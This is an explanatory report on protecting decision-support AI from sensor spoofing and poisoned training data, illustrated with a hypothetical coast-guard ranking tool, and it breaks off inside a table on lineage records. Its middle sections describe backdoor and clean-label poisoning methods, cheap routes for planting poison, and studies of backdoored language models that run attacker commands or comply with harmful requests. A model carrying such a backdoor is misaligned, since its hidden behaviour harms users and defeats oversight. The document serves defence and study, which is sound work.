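# Protecting decision-support AI from manipulated sensors and poisoned training data

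## Decision-support AI and the two ways its data can be corrupted

Decision-support AI is software that uses a trained model to raise alerts, rank cases or recommend actions, while a person formally decides. Developers train the model on past examples. Once in service, the software works on new readings, many of them from sensors such as radars, cameras and satellite-navigation receivers. An attacker can corrupt either kind of data. Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Sensor manipulation means any deliberate interference that makes a sensor report something false or nothing at all. Either can lead a person to act on a wrong alert or prevent them from receiving the right one.

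### What the software does, and who decides

The best-known military example in the United States is the Maven Smart System, which Army staff use to direct artillery. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that 20 people in the XVIII Airborne Corps used it in 2022 to do targeting work that had taken 2,000 during the Iraq war in 2003. Such systems gather sensor reports, imagery and intelligence in one store and suggest which threats to engage and with which units. Once a human approves, Maven automatically sends the fire order to the artillery unit.

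In medicine, decision-support AI is typically software that suggests a diagnosis or treatment for a particular patient. US law exempts some of this software from regulation as a medical device, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency currently interprets the exemption. One condition, quoted by the law firm Hooper Lundy, is that clinicians must be able to independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they are not intended to rely primarily on the software.

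The transport example, SMART, is newer. The US Federal Aviation Administration ordered it in June 2026, and it compares airline schedules, weather and airport capacity to predict traffic conflicts before aircraft take off, according to the FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026). In AVweb's *FAA Turns to AI To Ease ATC Strain*, the transport secretary, Sean Duffy, says the system would notify a controller up to two hours ahead that slightly changing one aircraft's path would remove a conflict. Dispatchers at Alaska Airlines already use a similar tool, which the airline's Bret Peyton calls "a decision-making aid" in OPB's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026).

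Suppose, as a simpler example, that a coast guard runs a coastal-watch tool. Every day the tool scores 10,000 vessel tracks, each the series of positions recorded for one ship, and about 20 of them deserve inspection. The positions come from four sources. One is the Automatic Identification System (AIS), through which a ship broadcasts its identity and satellite position by radio. The other three are coastal radar, cameras and satellite radar, which need no cooperation from the crew. The developers trained the model on 200,000 tracks, each labelled suspicious or ordinary, from six suppliers. A duty officer reads the top of the list of tracks ranked by score and decides where to send a patrol boat.

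The officer has formal authority over the decision, but the ranking in effect determines which ships the officer considers. Reading all 10,000 tracks at one minute each would take about 167 hours, a full day's work for 21 people. As a result, the officer can correct some errors caused by false data but not others. The officer can dismiss a harmless ferry pushed to the top of the list after a brief look, but will not see a smuggler pushed down to place 6,000 and so cannot correct its ranking.

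Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, argue that military decision-support systems also shape a decision before the human enters it, and that officers under time pressure can hardly verify the recommendations for themselves. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not cover these systems. Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, likewise writes that these tools highlight some options and obscure others. Her study, based on expert interviews and a workshop, ranked the human as the most vulnerable part of a military AI system, ahead of the data and the algorithms.

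The clinical rule addresses this worry by giving the person something to check. It works well against poor reasoning but much less well against false data, because the clinician reviews the same readings that misled the software. A doctor who looks up the falsified blood pressure behind a recommendation will find that it supports the recommendation. Human review protects the decision only to the extent that reviewers know something from outside the system.

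### The path from data to action

A model learns its decision logic from data, so anyone who can manipulate the data can manipulate the logic. *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with partners in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives this as the reason to protect data throughout a system's life. The guidance divides that life into six stages, from planning to monitoring, and lists maliciously modified data as a risk in every stage after the first. A slightly different division shows where each attack enters the coastal-watch tool.

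| Step | What happens in the coastal-watch tool | Where an attacker can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Six suppliers deliver 200,000 labelled tracks | Poisoning: a supplier, or an intruder in its systems, adds false tracks or changes labels |
| Training | Developers fit the model to the tracks | Poisoning: an insider or intruder alters the stored tracks before or during training |
| Validation | Developers score the model on tracks they held back | Poisoning: if the held-back tracks come from the same suppliers, they may carry the same corruption |
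| Live sensing | AIS, coastal radar, cameras and satellite radar supply positions | Sensor manipulation: a sensor reports a false position, or none |
| Recommendation | The model scores and ranks the day's tracks | Neither attack enters here; earlier corruption appears as a wrong rank |
| Action | The officer sends a patrol boat, or does not | Neither attack enters here; the error becomes a wasted trip or a missed ship |

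Validation deserves scrutiny because it is the step managers tend to rely on. A good score on held-back tracks shows that the model agrees with those tracks. It is weak evidence against poisoning if the attacker influenced both the training and held-back sets, and it reveals little about behaviour that appears only in circumstances the test did not include.

An attacker can corrupt the live data without touching any of the coast guard's own equipment. The usual methods are spoofing, which sends a sensor a counterfeit signal that it accepts as real, and jamming, which drowns a signal in noise so that the sensor loses it. *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues, 2026) traces how a spoofed position travels. Someone transmits imitation GPS signals stronger than the genuine ones. The ship's navigation system computes a wrong position from them and sends it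 to the AIS transponder, which broadcasts it to nearby ships and to monitoring services ashore. Every component after the receiver has worked as designed, and the false position reaches the coastal-watch tool looking like any other.

Raymaker and colleagues examined AIS ship-tracking data from more than 367,000 vessels between late November 2024 and early February 2025. They found 31 persistent hotspots of physically implausible movement, and strong evidence of GPS spoofing in at least 22 of them.

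Manipulated sensor data can also become poisoned training data. If the coast guard stores its live tracks and retrains the model on them a year later, any spoofed positions in those tracks become training examples, whether or not the spoofer intended this. NSA therefore tells operators to repeat verification and validation each time new data or user feedback enters a model, and to guard that data as strictly as the original training set.

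### Poisoning, sensor manipulation and ordinary faults

The standard taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, from the US standards institute NIST (2025), sorts them first by the stage at which they occur. Poisoning happens during training. By deployment the model is fixed, so an attacker who wants a wrong output has to change the input. Sensor manipulation does this at the point of measurement. *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019), a survey of attacks that use sound, light or electromagnetic waves, describes the result as a mismatch between a physical property and its digitised version.

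The two attacks happen at different times and so require different access. A poisoner needs to reach the training data, perhaps months before anything goes wrong, and can be far away when it does. A spoofer needs a transmitter within range of the receiver at the right moment. Poisoning stays in the model, wherever its owners install it, until somebody repairs or replaces it, and it can pass into other models that developers build on top. A false signal lasts only as long as the transmission, but it misleads every user of that sensor, including a ship's captain who uses no AI. The attacks also need separate remedies, because a better radar will not repair a poisoned model and clean training data will not correct a false position.

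A backdoor attack combines both kinds of corruption. The attacker poisons the training data to plant a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a word, a pattern or an object. In the coastal-watch tool, the trigger might be an unusual pattern of movement that leads the model to rate a ship as harmless. NIST notes that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both the training data and the live data.

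A poisoned model and a spoofed receiver can look the same to the officer, since both produce wrong rankings. An investigator can distinguish them by giving the model verified positions for the same ships and running it again. If the ranking is now correct, the sensors were at fault. If it is still wrong, the investigator has reason to suspect the model and its training data.

Suspicious data do not prove an attack, because models and sensors also fail on their own. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns commanders about systems working in settings unlike their training data, and about data that are scarce or skewed. At sea, transponders break, and two ships may appear under one identity number. Raymaker and colleagues separate such cases from regional spoofing by counting ships, because a transmitter that covers an area shifts the reported positions of many vessels at once,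 while a broken transponder affects one. The rule is sensible for their purpose, but a coast guard relying on it could miss a crew that deliberately falsifies its own AIS messages while its GPS works correctly, because this "self-spoofing" also affects only one ship.

The cause of an error matters even when the error rate is low. Suppose that random faults spoil 10 of the day's 10,000 tracks. On average, they will hit one of the 20 important ships once in 50 days. A smuggler needs to spoil only one track, and will choose his own. Accuracy in ordinary operation is therefore weak evidence of performance against an opponent, even where the first response to both a fault and an attack is to stop trusting the input.

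NIST separately classifies another attack, indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides malicious instructions in documents that a language model will read. The attacker does not need to poison training examples or manipulate a sensor.

### The defences in outline

Data lineage is the record of where each piece of data came from, who changed it and which models developers trained on it. NSA recommends a cryptographically signed ledger where people can add entries but cannot remove them without detection. If one of the six suppliers delivered bad tracks, the developers can find those tracks and every version of the model trained on them. They cannot tell from the ledger whether a track was accurate when it arrived.

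Sensor fusion combines readings from several sensors into one estimate. Engineers mostly use it for precision, but it can also reveal false data. If AIS places a ship 12 kilometres from its radar echo, at least one of the positions is wrong. Walter, Barrett and Tam (2025), in *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness*, built a maritime system on this principle using AIS, radar and cameras. They point out that deceiving several sources together is much harder than deceiving one, but in their tests, well-placed false AIS messages could still fool a basic fusion system when combined with radar and camera detections of a small object, such as a buoy.

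A fallback procedure is a reduced way of working, set in advance, that takes over when staff stop trusting an input or a model, or when software flags one as unreliable. For example, the coast guard might rank ships in one district without AIS for a few days and accept a cruder list. The advance preparation is the important part, and Kunertova similarly recommends that NATO keep rehearsed secondary systems for passing information.

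The human-review threshold is the rule that decides which cases go to a person instead of being handled automatically. Officers can examine only a small share of the 10,000 tracks that arrive each day, so the choice of cases matters as much as how carefully they review them. Reviewers also tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, which is another reason to give them a source outside the tool, such as a report from a patrol aircraft.

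### Why results from vehicles carry over only in part

Most sensor-attack experiments have used vehicles. Two reviews share the main title *SoK*, short for "systematization of knowledge". Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 121 papers on self-driving cars, ground robots and drones. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) reviewed 48 studies of road vehicles alone and found that few involved realistic testing on the road. They excluded other robots because they often rely on quite different sensing systems. Researchers have also attacked hard drives and medical devices, but work on ships is sparse. Walter and colleagues found few papers on the security of maritime AI, and ran their own trials at sea because attacks and defences often behave differently there than in a laboratory.

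The physics of sensor attacks on cars and drones applies fairly well to ships. A counterfeit satellite signal that overpowers the real one misleads a ship's receiver much as it misleads a drone's. The later steps of an attack transfer badly, and they matter just as much because, as Zhang and colleagues stress, fooling one component does not guarantee harm to the whole system. They give the example of a phantom car that an attacker creates in a vehicle's laser scanner. To cause hard braking, the phantom must either appear very close, which is technically difficult, or persist and move over many frames until the software predicts a collision. A false ship must instead form a believable track for minutes or hours, survive comparison with radar and cameras, shift the ranking, and then change what an officer does. The success rate of an attack on a car's camera therefore cannot be used to estimate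 how often a false ship would meet all these conditions.

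## How poisoned training data changes what a model decides

A model's output depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A small ranking tool may have thousands of them and a large language model has billions. For each example, the training software compares the model's output with the label and computes a loss, a number that grows with the error. It then changes the parameters slightly to reduce the average loss, and repeats this many times. In symbols, training looks for the θ that minimises

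(1/n) Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

Here θ stands for all the parameters and n for the number of examples. In the coastal-watch tool, xᵢ is one vessel track, yᵢ is its label (suspicious or ordinary), and ℓ is the loss on that track. The formula gives a planted track the same weight as a genuine one.

### Why a small share of poison can be enough

A poisoner can change a model's decisions about one kind of case by corrupting a small part of the training set, because most examples have little bearing on any particular decision. Suppose that 40 of 200,000 ship tracks show a ship stopping at night outside a certain bay, and that 30 of the 40 are labelled "suspicious". If the model has no other way to tell these tracks apart, the usual loss function is smallest when the model gives each of them a 75% chance of being suspicious. Now a supplier adds 200 tracks with the same movement, all labelled "ordinary".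 They make up about 0.1% of the training set but 200 of the 240 tracks with this movement, so the best-fitting estimate falls to 30 out of 240, or 12.5%. The next ship to stop there at night drops far down the officer's list, while the ranking of ships elsewhere barely changes.

A formula that Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, derive for smooth loss functions makes the point more generally:

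θ(ε) − θ(0) ≈ −ε H⁻¹ g

The left side is the shift in the parameters when a share ε of the training examples is poisoned. On the right, g is the gradient of the loss on the poisoned examples, measured at the clean solution θ(0), and the minus sign is there because training moves against the gradient. H is the curvature of the clean loss, which measures how strongly the clean data constrain the parameters. Because the formula uses the inverse, H⁻¹, the model shifts furthest in the directions that clean data constrain least. Rare patterns of movement tend to correspond to these directions.

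The same derivation helps explain why poisoning barely affects ordinary accuracy. The clean solution minimises the loss on clean data, so a small step away from it raises that loss only in proportion to ε². The loss on the attacker's examples is usually not at a minimum there, so it falls in proportion to ε. At a poison share ε of 0.1%, ignoring constants, the model's behaviour on those examples changes by one part in a thousand, while its ordinary accuracy drops by one part in a million.

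Real networks do not follow the formula exactly. When Halder and colleagues trained language models on randomly poisoned text, the loss of quality followed a power law with a fractional exponent instead of the predicted square, and the exponent changed with training time and model size. The theory therefore explains why small doses can work, but developers cannot use it to calculate a safe dose.

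### The attack as a two-level optimisation

A poisoner chooses examples but does not control what the developers' software learns from them. The attack is therefore one optimisation problem inside another. Slightly simplified from the version in Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, it reads:

Choose P to minimise A(θ(P); T),

where θ(P) is the θ that minimises L(θ; C ∪ P),

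with |P| ≤ m and S(P, C) ≥ τ.

P is the set of planted examples, C is the clean set, and C ∪ P is the two combined. The second line describes ordinary training, in which the developers minimise the average loss L over all the data, so the resulting parameters θ(P) depend on the poison. T is the set of cases the attacker cares about, such as the tracks of its own ships. A is the attacker's loss, which is low when the model treats those cases as the attacker wants. The last line limits the attacker to at most m planted examples, whose similarity to the clean data, S, must reach τ, the level needed to avoid suspicion.

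Solving this exactly is rarely practical, because testing each candidate P means retraining the model. Attackers with full access to the model can estimate how each example would shift it. Others can develop their poison on a substitute model and rely on it affecting the real one too, which according to Wang and Luan remains feasible even without access to the real model. The difficulty of the mathematics offers defenders little protection, because poisoning doesn't require optimisation. In the best-known experiments on language models, the researchers simply wrote poisoned documents to a fixed pattern.

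### Degradation, targeted errors and backdoors

Attackers who poison training data have different goals. A general degradation attack aims to make the model worse at everything, so that its owners stop trusting it or act on bad advice. A targeted attack causes errors only on chosen cases, such as one ship, one vessel type or one drug. A backdoor causes errors only when the input contains a specific trigger.

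To see why the distinction matters for testing, suppose the coastal-watch developers hold back another 20,000 clean tracks to test the model. Of these, 200 belong to refrigerated cargo ships, and 10 of the 200 are suspicious. A smuggling ring that uses such ships bribes someone at one of the six suppliers. The ring's trigger is a short sequence of turns that an honest crew would have no reason to make. The figures below are invented to show how each attack would affect the test results.

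| Model | Held-back tracks classified correctly | Suspicious refrigerated ships caught | The same ships with the trigger added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 19,000 of 20,000 (95.00%) | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| General degradation | 18,200 of 20,000 (91.00%) | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Targeted on refrigerated ships | 18,990 of 20,000 (94.95%) | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Backdoor | 19,000 of 20,000 (95.00%) | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

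The overall score reveals the general degradation but not the targeted attack, which developers will find if they also score each vessel type separately. Neither check reveals the backdoor. It shows up only in the last column, which developers cannot fill in unless they guess which turns to add.

Testing on tracks held back from the bribed supplier's data would favor the backdoored model. If 0.1% of the test set were poisoned, as in the training set, 20 of its tracks would combine the trigger with a false label. The backdoored model's output would match all 20 false labels and a clean model's would match none, so the backdoored model would score 0.1 percentage points higher.

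Once the tool is in use, a refrigerated ship that makes the trigger turns falls from twelfth place on the day's list to about 6,000th. The other 9,999 tracks keep their scores, and patrols still find smugglers who do not know the trigger, so the officer has good reason to think the tool works.

Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, recommend measuring several aspects of an attack, including how often the planted behaviour appears, how well the model performs on clean inputs, how much data the attacker had to alter, and whether the effect persists through later training. They also distinguish data poisoning from model poisoning, in which the attacker controls the training procedure and supplies the finished model to the victim. A coast guard that builds its tool on a downloaded model is exposed to both.

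### Flipped labels and clean labels

The simplest way to poison training data is to label examples falsely. The bribed supplier adds the turns to tracks that look like smuggling and labels those tracks ordinary. An experienced officer who saw one of these tracks would probably object to the label.

Clean-label poison would pass that inspection. The attacker alters the track itself instead of the label, so the officer would also call every planted track ordinary. Wang and Luan describe the usual principle as a collision of features, in which small changes make the planted example resemble, in the model's internal representation, the case that the attacker wants misjudged. The model then learns to treat that whole region of the representation as ordinary. The attacker generally needs to know more about the model than a label-flipper does, but is much harder to detect. Wang and Luan judge most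 defences applied during training, including filters that look for inconsistent labels, to be largely ineffective against it.

Fendley and colleagues also point to deleting training data, a method researchers have barely studied. A supplier could leave out the tracks of refrigerated ships that turned out to be smuggling. Every record it delivered would be accurate, so a checker would find no false example to remove.

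### How many poisoned documents it takes

Researchers long measured the strength of a poisoning attack as the percentage of training data that was poisoned. By that measure, large language models looked fairly safe, since most attackers couldn't plant even 0.1% of the training text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption that this percentage matters in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They kept the number of poisoned documents fixed while increasing the size of the models and their training sets.

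The researchers trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. For each of these eight set-ups, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data, and they ran every combination three times, producing 72 models. The poisoned documents were meant to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. To test this, the researchers gave each model 300 prompts with and without the phrase and compared the perplexity of the output, a measure of how improbable the text is. They counted the attack as successful if the phrase raised perplexity by more than 50.

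The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, raising perplexity by more than 200, but it did not work with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them.

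One explanation from Souly and colleagues is that larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the dilution. The bay example suggests another explanation, which is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so adding more of it provides no evidence against the planted rule. If that is right, the coast guard could not dilute a backdoor by buying more tracks from its other five suppliers, because none of those tracks would include the turns.

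Follow-up experiments gave similar results for other behaviours. Souly and colleagues resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. They varied the poison rate between 0.1% and 5%, and success depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had been trained on. The pattern also held in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task. In those experiments, the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

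Further training on clean data slowly reduced the language-switching backdoor's success rate over at least 1,700 additional steps. The speed of the decline depended on how the poisoned data had been mixed in, but the researchers drew no general rule from this because they had only three such comparisons.

Second-hand accounts tend to omit the limits of these results. ExecutiveGov, a trade publication for US government contractors, writes that 250 documents can backdoor a language model of any size, but the largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading models. The main target behaviour was harmless and easy to learn, and Anthropic, which took part in the study, describes the backdoors as simple and the behaviours as low-stakes. The study did not test whether the planted behaviour would survive all the later training a commercial model goes through.

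Research in 2026 has added some evidence, though nobody appears to have published a replication above 13 billion parameters. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) studied a different kind of attack, one that extracts private training data, and found that 100 poisoned samples stayed about as effective when the fine-tuning set grew from 2,500 to 10,000 examples. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, examined a more serious behaviour, in which a model working as a software agent runs a command chosen by the attacker. They used models of 600 million to 4 billion parameters and poisoned only the initial training text. The backdoor survived three later stages of clean training, and the poisoned models scored about as well as unpoisoned ones on ordinary tasks.

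The number of documents needed looks less constant for this harder behaviour. When Hu and colleagues reduced the number of poisoned documents to 2,500, ten times what Souly and colleagues had needed, the agent ran the command on only 1.4% of the test prompts. This result comes from a single training run. The figure of 250 comes from one easily learned behaviour, so planners should not treat it as a general threshold.

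Two of the 2026 studies also report different effects of model size. Hu and colleagues found that attacks succeeded more often in larger models. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted a preference for one company over its rival. After clean fine-tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million kept under 15%. Graf and colleagues used mostly smaller models than Hu and colleagues did, planted a mild bias instead of a command, and used different later training. Any of these differences could explain the contrast, and neither trend is a sound basis for predicting results in a model a hundred times larger.

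### False facts that need no trigger

A poisoner can also teach a model something false and wait for users to ask about it. Alber and colleagues at New York University tested this kind of attack on medical information in a 2025 Nature Medicine study. According to TechSpot, they chose 60 topics in general medicine, neurosurgery and medications, which appeared more than 14 million times in The Pile, a widely used collection of training text. They replaced 0.5% or 1% of the material on a chosen field with false medical text generated by GPT-3.5, and trained models on the altered copies. Those models gave more false answers about the targeted topics and more harmful answers about medical subjects the researchers had not touched.

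The researchers then reduced the misinformation to 0.001% of all the training data, and more than 7% of the model's answers still contained false information. That percentage is hard to interpret by itself, since unpoisoned models make medical errors too, but NYU Langone, the researchers' hospital, describes the increase in the risk of medical harm as significant. The poisoned models performed about as well as the clean ones on five standard medical benchmarks. Neither rewording the prompts nor further instruction training undid the damage, but a separate program caught 91.9% of the harmful content by comparing answers with a database of established medical relationships.

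Alber and colleagues estimated that a similar attack on a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens would take 40,000 articles, which would cost under $100 to generate. That is 160 times the 250 documents in the backdoor study. The difference makes sense because adding clean text adds true statements about the drug, which dilute a false claim, but adds nothing that contradicts a new trigger. In both attacks, the text costs too little to deter anyone, and getting it into the training set is harder than writing it.

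A false fact can also affect decisions in ways that direct questions do not reveal. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) gave eight models 1,000 training statements for each false fact, such as that the capital of France is Berlin. Each model then played a game in which it answered yes-or-no questions about which group of cities contained the capital, and a fixed rule used its answers to pick one of eight cards. When asked directly, the models preferred the false capital in at least 95.8% of cases. In the game, the false card came up only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than after truthful training. Accuracy fell by as much as 26.4 points, however, because muddled answers also led the rule to pick unrelated cities.

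The reverse case is more worrying for an auditor. With 500 false statements per fact, the smallest model still gave the right capital on some direct tests, but those same facts accounted for 26 of the 63 game boards on which the decision switched from the true city to the false one. A hospital that checks a diagnostic model by asking it factual questions may therefore pass a model whose recommendations have changed, so it should test the recommendations.

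Tian and Rizoiu also trained a model on real Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. The posts said that police had arrested more than 180 arsonists, when 183 people had faced legal action and police had charged 24 of them over deliberately lit fires. After this training, 15 of the model's 36 answers included the claim that arsonists had been arrested, compared with 1 of 36 after neutral training. The answers often repeated the story without the inflated number.

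### How poison gets into a training set

Carlini and colleagues argued in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical*, first released in 2023, that attackers could realistically poison large training datasets. Some large image collections distribute a list of web addresses instead of the images themselves, and each developer downloads the images later. If a web domain on the list expires, whoever buys it controls what later downloaders receive, so developers can end up training on images the curators never reviewed. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites their estimate that an attacker could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its 400 million captioned images, for about $60.

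Their other main route was Wikipedia, where a malicious edit can enter a periodic copy of the site even if volunteers soon reverse it. According to Souly and colleagues, Carlini and colleagues argued that an attacker might manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, or about 0.27% of Dolma, a typical training collection.

Graf and colleagues studied how much text planted across the rest of the web would survive the developers' own processing. They simulated comments on archived pages instead of posting real ones. About 3.4% of pages had a comment section they could detect, 71.9% of the planted comments survived the extraction of plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the filters for language and quality. The overall inclusion rate was therefore about 0.13%, roughly twice Wikipedia's 0.067% share of the documents in a recent version of Dolma. None of the text planted in advertisements got through,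 because the crawlers did not capture it.

Most of the coast guard's training data never appears on the open web, so a stranger cannot poison it by leaving comments. But it comes from just six suppliers, and one corrupt employee or compromised server could affect a sixth of it. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* similarly says that companies filter the data for commercial chatbots heavily, whereas hospitals, banks and government agencies often rely on narrower datasets with fewer checks. This seems right as a general worry, although people can actually inspect a small dataset.

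### When a system retrains on manipulated sensor logs

If a system learns from its own records, an attacker can poison it without access to the training data. The coastal-watch tool stores 10,000 tracks a day, or 3.65 million a year. Suppose patrols inspect 20 ships a day. After a year, the coast guard will know the correct labels for 7,300 tracks, or 0.2% of the total. Developers who want labels for the rest may be tempted to call a track ordinary when nobody reported a problem.

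A smuggler who falsifies his position once a week for a year and is never caught leaves 52 tracks in the log, all labelled ordinary. When the model is retrained on these tracks, it has 52 new examples of his style of false movement labelled as harmless, so it ranks him lower. He is then less likely to be inspected, which leads to more false labels the following year.

Accurate labels can also create a backdoor, even if nobody intends to plant one. For example, a transmitter ashore might disrupt satellite navigation for a month and make 50 ships a day appear to jump several kilometres. The officers recognise the interference and correctly mark all 1,500 tracks as ordinary. These tracks are only 0.04% of the year's log, but they may be nearly all of its examples of sudden jumps. The retrained model learns to associate sudden jumps with harmless ships, so it now rates a ship as safer if the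 crew fakes a jump in its broadcasts.

The strength of these effects would depend on how the developers label uninspected tracks. If they leave those tracks out of training, or record them as unknown, the smuggler's 52 tracks do no harm. This argument is based on how retraining works, and nobody appears to have measured the effect in a working maritime system.

### Poisoning outside the laboratory

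Almost everything known about the effects of poisoning comes from researchers who poisoned their own models. Evidence of real attempts is easier to find than evidence that they succeeded. ExecutiveGov reports on the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts. A study in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists described the network's activity as a coordinated attempt to make AI models repeat Russian propaganda, and the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab later found popular chatbots citing its sites. The material therefore reached users, but the citations don't establish that it changed any model's parameters, since a chatbot that searches the web can cite a page it never trained on. Tian and Rizoiu make the same distinction about an earlier incident, attributing the antisemitic answers that Amazon's assistant Alexa gave in 2020 to its choice of sources.

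Some artists use a tool called Nightshade to alter images in ways that people hardly notice but that make the images harder for AI systems to learn from. TechRadar describes this as part of a wider protest movement whose members discuss flooding the web with corrupted material. It reports no confirmed damage to a commercial model.

The usual defence example, which ExecutiveGov takes from the Modern War Institute at West Point, is still hypothetical. In it, an adversary manipulates how its vehicles appear in training images, and a targeting system later fails to recognise them. There appears to be no public, confirmed case in which poisoned training data led to a wrong military, medical or maritime decision.

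That absence is less reassuring than it would be for most kinds of attack. A sunken ship or a network outage prompts an investigation, but when a backdoored coastal-watch tool clears a smuggler, no alarm sounds, no patrol goes out, and the log lists the smuggler's ship as ordinary.

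## Recording data lineage so that each training record can be traced

A finished model contains no list of the examples it learned from. A coast guard that discovers false tracks in its training data can identify the affected models only if its developers recorded the data's history beforehand. To keep this record, called data lineage, the developers list their sources, compute a fingerprint of each file, sign it, log every later change, and tie each model version to the exact data used to train it.

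### Listing, hashing and signing the data

The list of sources can be much longer than the list of suppliers. The coastal-watch tool has six suppliers of tracks, but its developers may also use the coast guard's own stored tracks, duty officers' labels, a ship register and a downloaded base model. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, the New Zealand edition of guidance that agencies from eight countries issued in March 2026, extends the list to subcontractors. For example, Supplier 4 may have bought half its tracks from a company the coast guard does not know.

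The developers then compute a cryptographic hash of each file. A hash function is a public procedure that turns a file of any size into a short code of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 letters and digits. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing one digit of a ship's position gives a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same SHA-256 hash as a given file. To check a delivery, the developers recompute the hash and compare it with the one the supplier announced.

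This comparison fails to protect anyone if an intruder can replace both the file and the announced hash. A digital signature closes that gap. The supplier holds two linked keys, which are very long numbers. It keeps the private key secret and uses it to compute a signature from the hash. Anyone can test the signature with the public key, but cannot use that key to make a new one:

s = Sign(private key, H(file))

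Verify(public key, H(file), s) = yes or no

Here H(file) is the hash and s is the signature. If an intruder changes the file, the hash changes and the answer becomes "no". The coast guard also needs to know that the public key belongs to supplier 4, so NSA encourages organisations to use trusted certificate authorities, which confirm who owns a key. NSA also recommends signature methods that a future quantum computer could not break. This is sensible for lineage because a signature may have to remain trustworthy for as long as anyone uses the model.

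*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends signing a manifest, a list of files with their hashes, instead of signing each file separately. For a small model, one hash can cover everything. Larger models need a hash per file, and the largest may need one for each portion of a file. According to the paper, which deals mainly with models, the same approach works for datasets.

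A signature does not protect against changes made before signing. CoSAI advises producers to sign a model as early as possible, since an insider could alter it between the end of training and publication. Users should check the signature when they download the model and again just before they load it.

### Logging changes and tying models to data

Developers usually change data before training on it. They remove duplicate tracks, convert the rest to one position per minute and correct labels. The NSA recommends that whoever revises the data sign the revision, and that each lasting change be stored as a new entry that documents what changed.

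The log itself should be append-only, so that nobody can quietly rewrite an old entry. A simple method is to compute each entry's hash from the hash before it:

eₖ = H(eₖ₋₁ ‖ rₖ)

In this formula, rₖ is the text of entry k, the sign ‖ joins two pieces of text, and eₖ is the resulting hash. Altering entry 40 changes e₄₀ and therefore every later hash. An administrator who controls the whole log could recompute all of these hashes, so the coast guard should send the latest hash to an outside body, such as its auditor, every day. The hashes in a rewritten log would then not match the auditor's copies.

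An append-only log can conflict with the need to delete old data, as NSA acknowledges. The coast guard could delete the tracks but keep their hashes and log entries. It would still know which models had used the deleted tracks, but it could no longer examine those tracks.

The last step comes at training time. NSA tells operators to verify the database's certificate when they open the database for a training run, and to abort the run and audit the database if the check fails. After training, the developers save a signed record containing the hashes of all the data files, the code version, the settings, the identity of any parent model, and the hash of the finished model. The coast guard should also store the model version with each day's ranking. Otherwise it may not be able to tell which patrol decisions a poisoned model influenced.

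Tools for signing models are already in routine use. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that since March 2025 the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the format NVIDIA uses, in which one manifest can cover a model's parameters, configuration files and datasets.

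Tools for the training record are less mature. In June 2025, Maruseac and colleagues listed training-data sources among the information they still hoped to add, and in September CoSAI expected future releases to support signed provenance. A talk at SciPy (2025), a conference on scientific computing, described the goal as being able to identify which models had been trained on a poisoned dataset. A coast guard that wants this ability now may have to write some of the software itself.

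### What a lineage record should contain

Lisa Bobbit of Cisco, who co-chairs a committee on data provenance at the standards body OASIS, gives a general list of eight areas to record in *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI*: source, lineage, legal rights, privacy and protection, recency, data type, intended use and restrictions. Half of them concern what an organisation may do with the data. Tracing a poisoned record takes more detail about where it came from, especially for sensor logs, because a device that is accurate one day can be under attack the next.

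| Kind of data | Fields to record |
|---|---|
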